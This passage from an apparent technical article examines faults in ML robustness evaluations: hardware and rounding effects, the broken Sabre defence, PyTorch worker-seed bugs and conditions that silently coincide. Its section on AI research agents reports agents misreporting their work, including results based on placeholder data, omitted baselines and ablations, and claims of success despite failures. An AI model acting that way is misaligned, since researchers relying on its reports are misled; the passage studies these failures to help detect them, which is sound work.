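One finding does depend on the software. On GPUs, the accuracy of the film review program varied by more than 8 points in the environments supplied by the TensorFlow developers, because a bug in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network routines, made results non-deterministic for the type of network the program used. Nvidia had fixed the bug in June 2021, but an official TensorFlow environment from July 2022 still contained the old version. Coakley and colleagues fixed the problem by installing a newer version. They had found it only because they ran the same program in several environments, so a second software environment can be useful even when a second processor would add little.

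### What deterministic training costs

Deep learning libraries have settings that force deterministic calculations, but these usually slow training. TensorFlow's setting, for example, uses the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest. Srivastava and colleagues say that earlier methods that enforce a fixed order of addition significantly reduce efficiency. The slowdown depends on the network and the GPU, so researchers can most easily measure it by timing a few hundred training steps with the setting on and off.

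Deterministic settings make training repeatable only when the type of GPU stays the same. Srivastava and colleagues used the same software version, seed and deterministic settings on three types of Nvidia GPU, and training still gave different results. The GPUs have different numbers and sizes of computing units, so the software divides the additions among those units differently.

Srivastava and colleagues devised a way round this for customers who want to check that a company trained a model as promised. The company trains the model with more precise numbers than it needs and rounds them after each operation, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. A few remain, because one GPU may compute 0.4999 and round down while another computes 0.5001 and rounds up. The company therefore records which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor's program rounds them the same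 way. The researchers used this method to reproduce the training of a ResNet-50 exactly on all three GPU types.

Most robustness papers do not need exact replication. Deterministic training makes errors in code easier to find, since any change in the result must come from a change in the program. But if determinism makes training take 50% longer, a researcher who could have trained three networks can train only two, and for a claim about a training method, the third network is usually more useful than determinism.

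### Images on a decision boundary

Rounding differences rarely change the label of an ordinary image, but an attacker can search for images where they do. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) constructed images that the same network labels differently depending on which library multiplies its matrices. They tested six libraries, including ones from Intel, Nvidia and Apple, with networks trained on small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

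The search starts by moving an image close to the boundary between two classes. The program then assigns a different target class to each library, calculates how to change the image to make each library's target more likely, and averages these changes. Because the targets conflict, the image stays near the boundary. After each step the program rounds the pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the result is a valid image file. The search succeeds if it finds an image that each library labels differently.

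The rounding makes the search much harder, because the differences between libraries are tiny compared with one step in a pixel's value. Möller and colleagues still found such images, including some for libraries running on the same type of processor. Their attacker has full access to the network's weights and knows which libraries are in use. The result does not suggest that these images are common in ordinary test sets.

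Running the same model on different hardware or software can change its measured robust accuracy. An attack on a classifier pushes images towards a decision boundary, and if it stops as soon as the label changes, it may leave them only just on the other side. Another laboratory that runs the same attacked images on different hardware may then find that some get the correct label again. Attacks that keep pushing after the label changes should be less sensitive to this. Researchers can check for the problem by storing the attacked images and classifying them on a second machine, which takes one pass through the network per image, compared with the hundreds that the attack may have taken.

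### Proofs that fail for the deployed network

Certified robustness is not supposed to depend on a particular attack, but a proof may not apply to the calculation that the deployed computer performs. Szász (2025) points out that verification methods analyse a theoretical network with exact arithmetic. A real computer rounds, so the result depends on the order of its additions.

A correct proof based on exact arithmetic may not hold on the computer that runs the network, as the earlier example with 7, 4 and −5 shows. Suppose a network reports frost whenever the sum of these numbers is above 5.5. The exact sum is 6, so a verifier can prove that the network reports frost. But if the deployed computer keeps one significant digit and adds from left to right, it gets 5 and reports no frost.

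Szász built networks to exploit this gap, and all the verifiers tested were vulnerable to them. This is a serious problem for a customer who does not trust the network's supplier, since the supplier could hide behaviour that appears only on certain hardware. It is much less worrying when researchers train the network themselves for a robustness experiment, because nobody designed it to magnify rounding errors. Failures should then occur mainly where the verifier proved robustness by a very small margin. If the verifier shows that the correct class leads by at least 0.1 and outputs on different machines differ by 0.00001, the label is safe in practice, though not proven to be. Researchers can report how many of their certified images have margins close to the numerical deviation.

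When a verifier finds a counterexample, it returns the altered image and the network's output for that image. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 verification competition, some tools' outputs were missing or did not match those the organisers computed with onnxruntime, a standard program. The organisers therefore ignored the tools' outputs and judged each counterexample by running the altered image through onnxruntime. A mismatch can come from rounding or from an error in the tool. Using a single reference program settles disputes in either case, but the result applies only to that program and the machine it runs on.

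Hardware also affects how many proofs a verifier can finish before the time limit. The competition offered three types of rented machine at equal cost, one with 64 virtual CPU cores and no GPU and the other two with fewer cores and a GPU. Of the seven tools in the results, four ran on one of the GPU machines and three on the CPU machine. Offering this choice is a fair way to compare tools that suit different hardware, but a 100-second limit allows a different amount of calculation on each machine. A paper that compares its verification times with published ones should state both machines, because a faster GPU could raise certified robustness without an improvement in the method.

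### What to record and when to use a second machine

Schlögl and colleagues recommend that researchers document their computing hardware in detail and publish some intermediate results at high precision, so that others can see where their calculation starts to differ. For a vision paper, the following information would cover the effects described above:

- the processor and GPU models, the number of CPU cores, and the numerical precision
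- the versions of the deep learning library, GPU driver and lower-level libraries such as cuDNN, and any deterministic settings
- the exact weights file, and any tool that converted it to another format
- the library that decoded and resized the images, the resizing method and the final image size
- whether the corrupted images came from the benchmark's own files

A software container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs, records much of this automatically. But it does not control which hardware runs the program, and it does not prevent library bugs, since the TensorFlow environment with the old cuDNN bug was a container. Researchers should also store the output for every image, because two runs with equal accuracy may disagree on hundreds of images.

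Repeating an accuracy measurement on a second machine is rarely worth much expense when the network is fixed and the test set has thousands of ordinary images. The standard error of 0.19 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is about 95 images, and changing the processor would probably change only a few predicted labels, if any. For a claim about a training method, more training runs are a better use of the same computing time. If several machines are available, researchers can spread the runs across them at no extra cost, as long as they train every method on every machine. If one method runs only on older GPUs and another only on newer ones, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the hardware.

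Testing on a second machine is more useful when the claim depends on small margins, as with attacked images and certified robustness. It is also useful when the network will run on different equipment, such as a phone or a hospital computer. In that case, the test should use the final converted network and the device's own image-loading code. The test can be small. If 300 randomly chosen images all keep their labels after conversion, the true share of changed labels is probably below 1%. A faulty conversion like the worst ones in DeltaNN would show up within the first few images.

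## Sabre: a robustness claim that rested on a code error

One faulty line of evaluation code can raise a measured robust accuracy from 0% to more than 90%, whereas changing the processor rarely changes it by much. Such an error occurred in the evaluation of Sabre, a defence that Diallo and Patras (2024) presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer security conference. Sabre filters each image to remove noise that an attacker may have added, reconstructs the image and passes it to a classifier. Carlini (2024) showed in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the attack in the evaluation had not worked, and that a corrected attack defeated Sabre on every image.

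### How a gradient-based attack works

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with an attack that uses gradients. A classifier's loss is a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeats the following step many times:

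new image = clip(image + α × sign(gradient))

Here α is the step size, "sign" keeps only the direction for each pixel, and "clip" keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. A one-step attack does this once, while a many-step attack recalculates the gradient after each step, so later steps can correct earlier ones.

An image counts as robust if the attack finds no altered version that the model mislabels. Since a stronger attack might find one, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, whereas certified robustness is a lower bound. Random testing is a poor substitute for a good attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

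Errors in attack code usually make the defence look more robust. Researchers may publish a surprisingly high robust accuracy without checking for the kind of bug they would look for if the accuracy were surprisingly low.

Gradient masking is a common reason for attacks to fail. The defence still has adversarial examples, but its gradients don't lead the attack to them. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. Pixels at 0.62 and 0.63 both become 1, so a small change has no effect on the loss. The gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started, even though moving the pixel below 0.5 might change the label.

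Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that seven of nine defences at a major machine learning conference that year depended on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one partially. To get past steps like rounding, they run the defence unchanged to compute its answer, but use a substitute gradient to decide how to alter the image. If the step changes images only slightly, they can compute the substitute gradient as if the step did nothing.

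A poor substitute can also make an attack fail. Suppose a preprocessing step turned each image into its negative, swapping light and dark. An attacker who ignored that step when computing gradients would move every pixel the wrong way.

### Warning signs in the published results

Sabre's published results contained a number that no classifier could achieve. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the evaluation went up to a limit of ε = 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from the middle value. The classifier must then give the same answer for every image, and with ten equally common digits it will be right 10% of the time. (The digit 1 is slightly more common than the others in MNIST's test set, so the exact ceiling is about 11%.)

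Carlini gives Sabre's reported accuracy at this limit as about 92.66% in his paper and as "over 60%" in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. This difference doesn't affect his argument, since both figures are far above the ceiling. His argument also doesn't depend on how Sabre works or which version of the code Diallo and Patras ran.

The blog post gives a similar example from the previous year's conference, a paper reporting that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other.

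Sabre's accuracy also rose under attack, from 83% to 94% in one comparison. Diallo and Patras replied that the defence removes noise from its inputs, which improves accuracy. Filtering may well help on noisy images, but it cannot explain this result. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, which would have lowered accuracy to 83%, so the attacks in the evaluation were weaker than no attack.

Attacks with many steps also did worse than attacks with one step. They should do at least as well, because they can correct a bad first step. When they do worse, the gradients they follow are probably not useful for finding adversarial examples.

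### The code error and the later versions

The released evaluation code used a substitute gradient for Sabre's filter, even though the filter's own gradient worked and the substitute matched it poorly. When Carlini changed one line so that the attack used the filter's own gradient, robust accuracy fell to 0%. The change affected only how the attack searched for images and left Sabre's output for any given image unchanged.

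Carlini reported the error to Diallo and Patras, who said that the first release of their code had been incomplete and supplied a version with an additional rounding step that the paper had not described. This time the attack lacked a substitute gradient that it needed. Carlini added one, again by changing one line, and broke the new version too.

The rounding step makes the paper's claims harder to interpret. At ε = 0.3, the usual limit on MNIST, the formula in the code rounds to whole numbers, so every pixel becomes 0 or 1. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding alone would undo a change of 0.3 to them. Any robustness the revised version had on MNIST might therefore have come from the rounding and not from the filter the paper is about.

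Diallo and Patras then said that the revision needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini says that he emailed them six times over six weeks and appealed to the conference's programme chairs, but received neither the code nor a description of the change. He published his findings on 6 May 2024. The new code arrived about three weeks later, with some 300 lines of changes that the paper did not describe, and Carlini broke the updated defence by disabling one line. He last revised his paper on 1 July 2024. Diallo and Patras do not appear to have published another rebuttal since.

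Diallo and Patras said they left out the details because these were not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini answers that if the rounding step was necessary, the paper should have described it, and if it wasn't, the defence should have survived without it. Most of this history comes from Carlini, who is a party to the dispute. Diallo and Patras may have run their experiments on code that differed from the first release, as they say. But no missing component could account for the result at ε = 0.5, because the grey-image ceiling applies to every classifier.

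### Testing the attack on a model with a known weakness

An impossible number proves that an evaluation is wrong, but a faulty attack can also produce plausible numbers. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a positive control to detect such attacks. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, then check whether the attack can find it.

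The test builds a new two-class problem around each test image:

1. Draw random altered images well inside the limit ε, and others exactly at the limit.
2. Pass both groups through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner images, including the original, in one class and the images at the limit in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
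4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the unaltered image.

Every image at the limit is now an adversarial example, so an adequate attack should find one. The test score is the share of test images for which the attack finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack does, the test is too easy to be informative.

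They applied the test to a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, which nobody had yet broken. The original attack scored 0.04, so it missed a known adversarial example 96% of the time. The cause was batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance. These statistics come from the current batch of images during training but should be frozen at stored values during testing. The evaluation code let them change, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack.

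Freezing the statistics and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy to at most 1%. Zimmermann and colleagues report the two changes together, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from each.

Another previously unbroken defence used a detector to reject suspicious images. Its reported robust accuracy was 99%, but the attack used to measure it did not account for the detector. The test for such defences has two parts, one where the attack must avoid the detector and one where it must trigger it. The original attack scored 0.26 on the first part and 0.63 on the second. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

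The test flagged 11 of 13 flawed evaluations. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to 98%. Of the two it missed, one passed because random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy. In the other, the attack worked but pushed each image away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of from the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because its new classifier always labels the original image correctly.

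A low score does not always mean the robustness estimate is badly wrong. Four of the improved attacks broke the defences they targeted but still failed the test. A failed test is a reason to strengthen the attack and measure robust accuracy again. The change in robust accuracy shows how much the attack's weakness affected the estimate.

### Which reporting rules would have caught each fault

Carlini and colleagues had published rules for nearly all these problems in 2019. The table matches each fault to the most relevant one.

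| Fault | Rule from 2019 |
|---|---|
| Sabre: impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Plot accuracy against ε until it reaches zero, and check for values above the grey-image ceiling |
| Sabre: higher accuracy under attack | Report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy |
| Sabre: many-step attacks weaker than one-step attacks | Check that many-step attacks do better |
| Sabre, first code: poor substitute gradient | Try attacks that use no gradients, which should do worse than those that do |
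| Sabre, revised code: no usable gradient through the rounding | Use a substitute gradient for any step that lacks a useful one |
| Sabre: rounding step missing from the paper | Release the exact code and model, and test with components removed |
| Batch-normalisation statistics not frozen | Try the attack on a model built to be vulnerable |
| Attack ignored the detector | Attack the complete defence |
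| Attack used the predicted label as its target | Compare results image by image |

A reviewer could have applied the first three rules to Sabre without running any code. The 2019 paper includes the grey-image ceiling as an example. The rule about vulnerable models originally applied to new attacks, but the batch-normalisation case is a good reason to apply it to familiar ones too, because the attack there was ordinary PGD.

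Comparing results image by image also prevents a subtler overestimate. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 70. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, but both attacks fail on only 30 images. Robust accuracy should be 30%, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works on a given image. Readers can't calculate this figure if a paper reports only the average for each attack, so authors should store the result of every attack on every image.

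The number of attack steps is another setting to report. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number to see whether the attack succeeds more often. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at ε = 8/255, they found that attacks with full access to the model generally levelled off within 100 or 1,000 steps, depending on the case.

They warn that following the whole list does not guarantee a sound evaluation and is not always necessary. An ineffective defence could satisfy every rule. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, did not satisfy them all, yet it was one of the strongest defences of the time. In Athalye and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, it kept 47% accuracy, while the four defences with masked gradients fell to between 0% and 9%.

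### Attack suites and leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Many papers now use AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that saves researchers from choosing and tuning their own. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the suite as a combination of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, the Square Attack and two versions of PGD that need no manual settings. The Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, so it can expose a defence that merely hides its gradients.

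Testing a defence with several attacks is useful because the results can differ widely. Zimmermann and colleagues report that one defence's accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under an automatic version of PGD and 0.71% under the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack.

The results of a standard attack suite still depend on the code it is run on. If that code replaces a useful gradient with a poor one, as Sabre's did, all three gradient-based attacks will use the poor one. Unfrozen batch normalisation could disrupt all four attacks in the suite. Random noise inside a defence also makes it difficult to attack. Carlini and colleagues found in 2019 that randomised models were the most common reason gradient-free attacks failed. An attack on such a model should average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

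This matters for current work such as *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters Achieve Supralinear and Scalable Adversarial Robustness in CNNs* (2026), which adds Gaussian noise and a smoothing filter to adversarial training. The paper reports second place on AutoAttack and third overall on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. To judge such a result, readers need to know both the rank and how the attack handled the noise and the filter.

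Language models can now do some of the re-testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences without human help. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences designed as exercises but only 37% of those from real research code. Coding agents have improved considerably since then. Anyone can check the images an agent produces when it breaks a defence, but a failed attack doesn't show that the defence is robust, because the agent may just have used a weak attack.

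## Results that come out identical across conditions

Readers could recognise the fault in Sabre's evaluation because one of its numbers was impossible. Other faults leave every number plausible. The random crops in a training run, or the two models in a comparison, may be identical when they should differ, so the paper describes an experiment that was never run.

The best-documented case involves programs that trained networks with PyTorch but drew random numbers with NumPy. When such a program prepared images in several parallel processes, the processes often drew the same random numbers.

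### How parallel workers drew the same numbers

Researchers usually crop, flip or otherwise alter training images at random, so that the network sees a new version of each image in every epoch. To save time, PyTorch can divide this work among several worker processes. The fault then arose in four steps:

1. NumPy's random number generator has an internal state, which determines every number it will return.
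2. PyTorch started the workers by forking, the usual method on Linux. Forking gives each worker a copy of the main program's memory, including the generator's state.
3. The workers prepared different images but drew from identical generators. The first image in each worker therefore got the same crop, and so did the second.
4. The workers shut down at the end of the epoch. They had advanced only their own copies of the generator, so the next epoch's workers started from the old state and drew the same numbers again.

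The PyTorch 1.9 release notes, published later in 2021, demonstrate the fault with two workers that each draw a random number for two items.

| Item | Worker | Version 1.8.1, epochs 1 and 2 | Version 1.9, epochs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | 340, 340 | 8715, 1374 |
| 1 | first | 7512, 7512 | 5555, 996 |
| 2 | second | 340, 340 | 6379, 143 |
| 3 | second | 7512, 7512 | 1432, 3507 |

The harm depended on whether the program shuffled the images. If it did not, the network trained on the same crop of each image in every epoch. Most programs do shuffle, using PyTorch's own generator, which did not have the fault. Each image then got a different crop in each epoch, but from a short list. With 50,000 images and four workers, the list had 12,500 entries, whereas 100 epochs of correct training would use 5 million.

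Even the short list is long enough for simple augmentations. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 shifts each image by up to four pixels in each direction and may flip it, which allows only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions. With random noise, every draw should produce a new pattern, but the network would see the same 12,500 patterns repeatedly. The fault could also affect a robustness test in which a researcher adds random noise to the test images five times to measure how much the score varies. The researcher could get five identical scores and report no variation.

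Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, drew attention to the fault on 11 April 2021. *the quest for prng*, a blog post from the discussion that followed, describes Tanel Pärnamaa's survey of public projects that used PyTorch. He started with more than 100,000 and kept the thousands that defined their own dataset, combined NumPy's random numbers with parallel loading, and were simple enough to analyse automatically. More than 95% of these had the fault, including PyTorch's official tutorial.

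That percentage applies only to projects with the risky combination, not to all PyTorch projects. Pärnamaa searched for a pattern in the code but did not retrain the affected models, so the survey cannot show how many published results were wrong. HamsterHuey, a GitHub user, warned that the same problem probably affected the object detector CenterNet. A user of MONAI, a medical imaging library, had assumed that the library prevented the problem and found that it did not.

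Some people denied that this was a bug. A user in the forum thread *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?* calls it a well-documented "gotcha", and the later *the quest for prng* calls it a feature. The documentation, as quoted in *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*, did warn that workers might share seeds for other libraries. That warning is a fair defence of PyTorch, but it does not excuse a paper that reports independent random crops when its program did not produce them.

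### What later versions fixed

Since version 1.9, PyTorch has given each worker a different NumPy seed in each epoch. The developers considered giving NumPy the same seed as Python's built-in generator, but according to a follow-up change, both generators use the same algorithm and would have produced identical sequences. If a program used one generator for crops and the other for brightness, its crop and brightness choices would have been correlated.

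The new default does not override seeds that users set themselves. Some programs had worked around the fault by adding the worker's number to a fixed seed, which makes the workers differ from one another, but every epoch still repeats the last. In June 2022, users of the object-detection library MMDetection were still discussing worker seeds in OpenMMLab's *potential bugs when mmdetection runs on pytorch 18*. Suggested remedies included changing the seed each epoch and keeping the workers running between epochs so that their generators don't restart.

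The fault can also return when a program creates its own generator object through NumPy's newer interface. In PyTorch 2.6, *worker.py*, the file that sets up each worker, reseeds only the shared generators of Python, PyTorch and NumPy. If the dataset stores its own generator object, every worker gets a copy in the same state.

Albumentations, an image augmentation library, also keeps its own random number generators, but it combines their seed with each worker's seed to prevent duplicates. Setting NumPy's global seed doesn't affect these generators. According to the Albumentations documentation, the same seed produces different augmentations with one worker than with four, so a paper should report the number of workers as well as the seed.

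Results that should be identical can also differ. Luugaaa (2025) reported in *Fix determinism in augmentation* that the augmentation code of nnU-Net, a program for outlining structures in medical images, seeded NumPy in each worker but not PyTorch. Training runs with the same seed therefore got different augmentations.

### Conditions that are secretly the same

The data-loader fault repeats random numbers within one training run. In another group of faults, the setting under study never reaches the network, which affects comparisons between runs.

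Two different weight files can give the same score because neither one loaded. PyTorch matches the weights in a saved file to a network's layers by name and normally stops with an error if the names differ. Researchers often switch this check off because they have replaced the last layer on purpose. If training on several GPUs has then added a prefix to every name in the file, nothing matches, and the program continues with the weights the network already had. Those may be standard pretrained weights with respectable accuracy, in which case the result looks plausible.

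Part of a network can also go untrained by mistake. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares ways of training language models to recognise unsafe prompts, reports a defect of this kind found after the main experiment. The researchers had added a new output section to a model but set only its final layer to be trained, so the rest of the section kept its initial values. They corrected the setting and repeated the runs.

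Conditions can give identical or nearly identical results because the option meant to distinguish them has no effect or only part of its intended effect. From version 1.6 to 1.8.1, PyTorch's standard attention layer had an option to leave out its bias terms, which are constants added to its outputs, but the option removed them only from the first part of the layer and not the last. An experiment on the effect of removing all biases would have tested a smaller change than its settings implied. A more recent case appears in *same_on_batch=True does not enforce batch-consistent randomness for several intensity augmentations* (2026), from Kornia, a library of image operations. The option should apply the same random change to every image in a batch, but it did not do so for Gaussian noise and at least five other augmentations. For those augmentations, an experiment comparing the option on and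 off would have tested the same condition twice.

A later step in training can remove the difference between conditions. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that three of four planned conditions were nearly the same intervention because of gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a maximum length. For example, if one condition doubled the loss, a gradient of (3, 4) would become (6, 8), but clipping to a maximum length of 1 would turn both into (0.6, 0.8). The mistake did not affect the results because the researchers had planned to run those conditions only if another test gave a certain result, and it did not.

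**Ablations that remove nothing.** An ablation removes one component to see whether it matters. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes one meant to destroy the links between where a program sets a value and where it uses it. The first version made a consistent one-to-one substitution, like renaming every x to y throughout the program, so all the links survived. The researchers wrote a full draft with a conclusion about these links before they measured how many remained. The corrected ablation supported one of their claims, but they had to drop another.

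Results can come out identical because the conditions share a file. Researchers often save a network's internal features to avoid computing them again. If the file's name includes the dataset but not the corruption, a test on foggy photographs may load the features of the clean ones. Similarly, if every training run saves its best model as "best.pt" and testing starts after the last run, all the conditions use the last run's model. A related mistake gives the best and last epochs the same score. In PyTorch, storing a network's weights in a variable stores a reference to them, not a copy, so the "best" weights keep changing as training continues.

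An attribution map explains the score of one class. Suppose a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and a researcher requests a map for each. If the program always explains the top prediction, whichever class is requested, the two maps will be identical. The researcher might mistake this bug for a finding that the network uses the same evidence for both animals.

### Faults in experiments by AI agents

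AI agents that write and run their own experiments make some of the same mistakes. *EXP-Bench* (2025) describes agents that left Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing out of the code for experiments that required them. Mixup blends pairs of training images, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and label smoothing makes the training labels less certain. If the code omits these techniques, a comparison of training with and without them compares two identical conditions. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, based its reported results on synthetic or placeholder data in 8 of 10 tasks.

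Newer agents still have these problems. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found baselines that appeared in an agent's plan but not in its code, and ablations that were specified but never run. Rates varied widely between agents. The worst, Kimi Code, had a 77% rate of mismatch between its papers and its stored results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at automated research, in which one recurring failure was declaring success despite obvious failures.

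Rerunning the code does not reliably expose such faults. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 code repositories produced by agents and found that 28 had at least one inconsistency between the code and the paper's claims. Eight of the 28 still reproduced the published numbers, because the faulty code produced the same numbers each time. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes an agent that matched a published score almost exactly, but on a different subset of the data.

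Success messages are no better as evidence. During a trial run for *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), a simulation exited normally after a fatal input error, and another program would have supplied the wrong database and reported it as verified. The researchers found more than a dozen such cases and made a rule of judging success by the files an experiment produced.

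Some evidence suggests that inspecting those files helps. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected 800 research attempts by eight combinations of agent software and language model. Human experts marked the failures in 50 of them. A language model that read only the transcripts found 63.5% of these failures, while an agent that could also inspect the code, logs and data found 80.7%. The agent also had more detailed instructions, so file access may explain only part of the gain.

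### How often equally good models tie

Identical scores can also be a coincidence. Suppose two models have the same true accuracy, and let m be the number of test images that exactly one of them classifies correctly. The other images add equally to both scores. If each of the m images is equally likely to favour either model, independently of the rest, the models tie when each wins exactly half of them. For an even m, the probability is

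P(tie) = C(m, m/2) / 2ᵐ ≈ √(2/(πm))

where C(m, m/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the m images. An odd m cannot produce a tie. If one model is really better than the other, a tie is less likely than the formula implies.

| Images that exactly one model gets right | Probability of a tie |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% |
| 100 | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 1.1% |

On ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, m = 5,000 would mean that exactly one of the two models is right on each of 5,000 photographs, or 10% of the set. A reader who has only the two accuracies does not know whether m is even, so the probability is about half as large, or 0.6%.

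An exact tie is therefore strong evidence of a fault in a large test and weak evidence in a small one. Suppose one experiment in 50 has a fault that makes two conditions identical, and the models are otherwise equally good. If m would be 5,000 without the fault, a tie raises the probability of a fault from 2% to about 64%. If m would be 10, a tie raises it only to about 8%.

Rounding makes ties much more common. With m = 5,000, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71 images. Rounding accuracy to one decimal place groups together scores that differ by up to 50 images, so two equally good models will show the same figure about 27% of the time. With two decimal places, this falls to about 3%. Authors can make accidental ties easier to recognise by reporting the number of correct images, or the average loss, which almost never ties by chance when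 printed to many digits.

Larger tables also contain more chance ties. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, so at m = 5,000 a table of their unrounded scores should contain about one exact tie. Several ties between the same two models are much harder to explain by chance. If two models have identical scores on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, a fault is far more likely than chance, unless both score 0% or 100% throughout.

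### When identical results are correct

Two attribution methods with different names can be the same calculation. Gradient times input multiplies each input value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that value. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

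A small network with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 shows why they can agree. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂) = 0

output = 2h₁ + 5h₂ = 6

The second neuron is inactive, so near this input the output equals 2x₁ + 2x₂. Both gradients are 2, so gradient times input gives 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. LRP assigns the full output of 6 to h₁, then divides it in proportion to the inputs' contributions to h₁, which are 2 and 1. This also gives 4 and 2.

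The same argument works for deeper networks. In its basic form, LRP gives input i of a layer the relevance

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the input's value, wᵢⱼ is its weight in neuron j, and zⱼ is that neuron's total before the ReLU. Suppose Rⱼ already equals neuron j's output times its gradient. An active ReLU has an output equal to zⱼ, so the two cancel and leave aᵢwᵢⱼ times the gradient. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to either method. Adding over the neurons gives aᵢ times its own gradient, so if the methods agree at one layer they agree at the layer before it. They agree at the output, where both start from the class score.

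The equality between LRP and gradient times input fails for versions of LRP that treat positive and negative contributions differently, and generally for activation functions other than ReLU. It also fails if one method is applied to the class score and the other to the probability computed from it. A paper that compares the two methods should therefore state the exact LRP rule. With the basic rule on a ReLU network, identical maps confirm that the code is correct but are not independent evidence about the model.

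Maps for two classes can match for a similar reason. If a network has only the classes "pneumonia" and "healthy", their probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of one is the negative of the other. Many programs discard the sign before drawing the map, which makes the two maps identical.

Ties in robustness tests can also occur without an error. Two undefended models may both score 0% under a strong attack, in which case m is zero and a tie is certain. But if an attack leaves a model's accuracy exactly unchanged, the attack's gradients may all have been zero, as happens when a defence rounds pixel values.

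### Finding the fault

Comparing accuracy is a poor way to find these problems. *The challenge of reproducible ML* (2021) compared the scores of a vision network on faulty and corrected versions of its software, planning 50 training runs for each. Only one bug had a statistically significant effect, and it was in code for a different type of network, so the effect may have been due to chance. The experiment shows that the other bugs could easily go unnoticed, though it does not prove that they had no effect.

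A good first step is to compare the predicted probabilities image by image. If two supposedly different models agree to the last digit on every image, they almost certainly used the same weights and inputs. If they disagree on hundreds of images but classify the same number correctly, the tie is probably a coincidence.

When the outputs are identical, checksums can help locate the cause. A checksum is a short code computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if any part of the data changes. Researchers can compute one for the weights in memory just before the test and another for the pixel values entering the network. If the weight checksums match between conditions, both used the same model. Matching pixel checksums are expected when two models classify the same photographs, but not when one condition should have added fog. If both checksums differ between conditions and the outputs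 still match, the program may be reading stored features instead of computing new ones.

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) gives an example. The researchers recomputed a table of random rearrangements and matched it to a stored checksum. When they substituted the seed formula from their second benchmark, they got an identical table, so both benchmarks had used the same rearrangements. They did not repeat the analysis, noting that using identical seeds is not itself an error. That is reasonable if each benchmark is interpreted separately, but anyone combining the two results should not treat their random errors as independent.

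Checksums are less useful for checking a repeated training run on a GPU, where rounding can change the weights even with a fixed seed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* originally required exact agreement for such runs, but later required matching software and settings, and accuracy within three standard deviations of the original average. For one condition, this range allowed accuracy to differ by about 6 points, which is wide enough to miss many faults. Checking that the settings match also does not detect an option that the program never reads.

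Controls can detect such an option because their correct results are known in advance. As a positive control, researchers can set the option to an extreme value that must change the output. As a negative control, they can load the same model twice and check that both copies give the same output. The table lists several faults and a quick test for each.

| Possible fault | Test |
|---|---|
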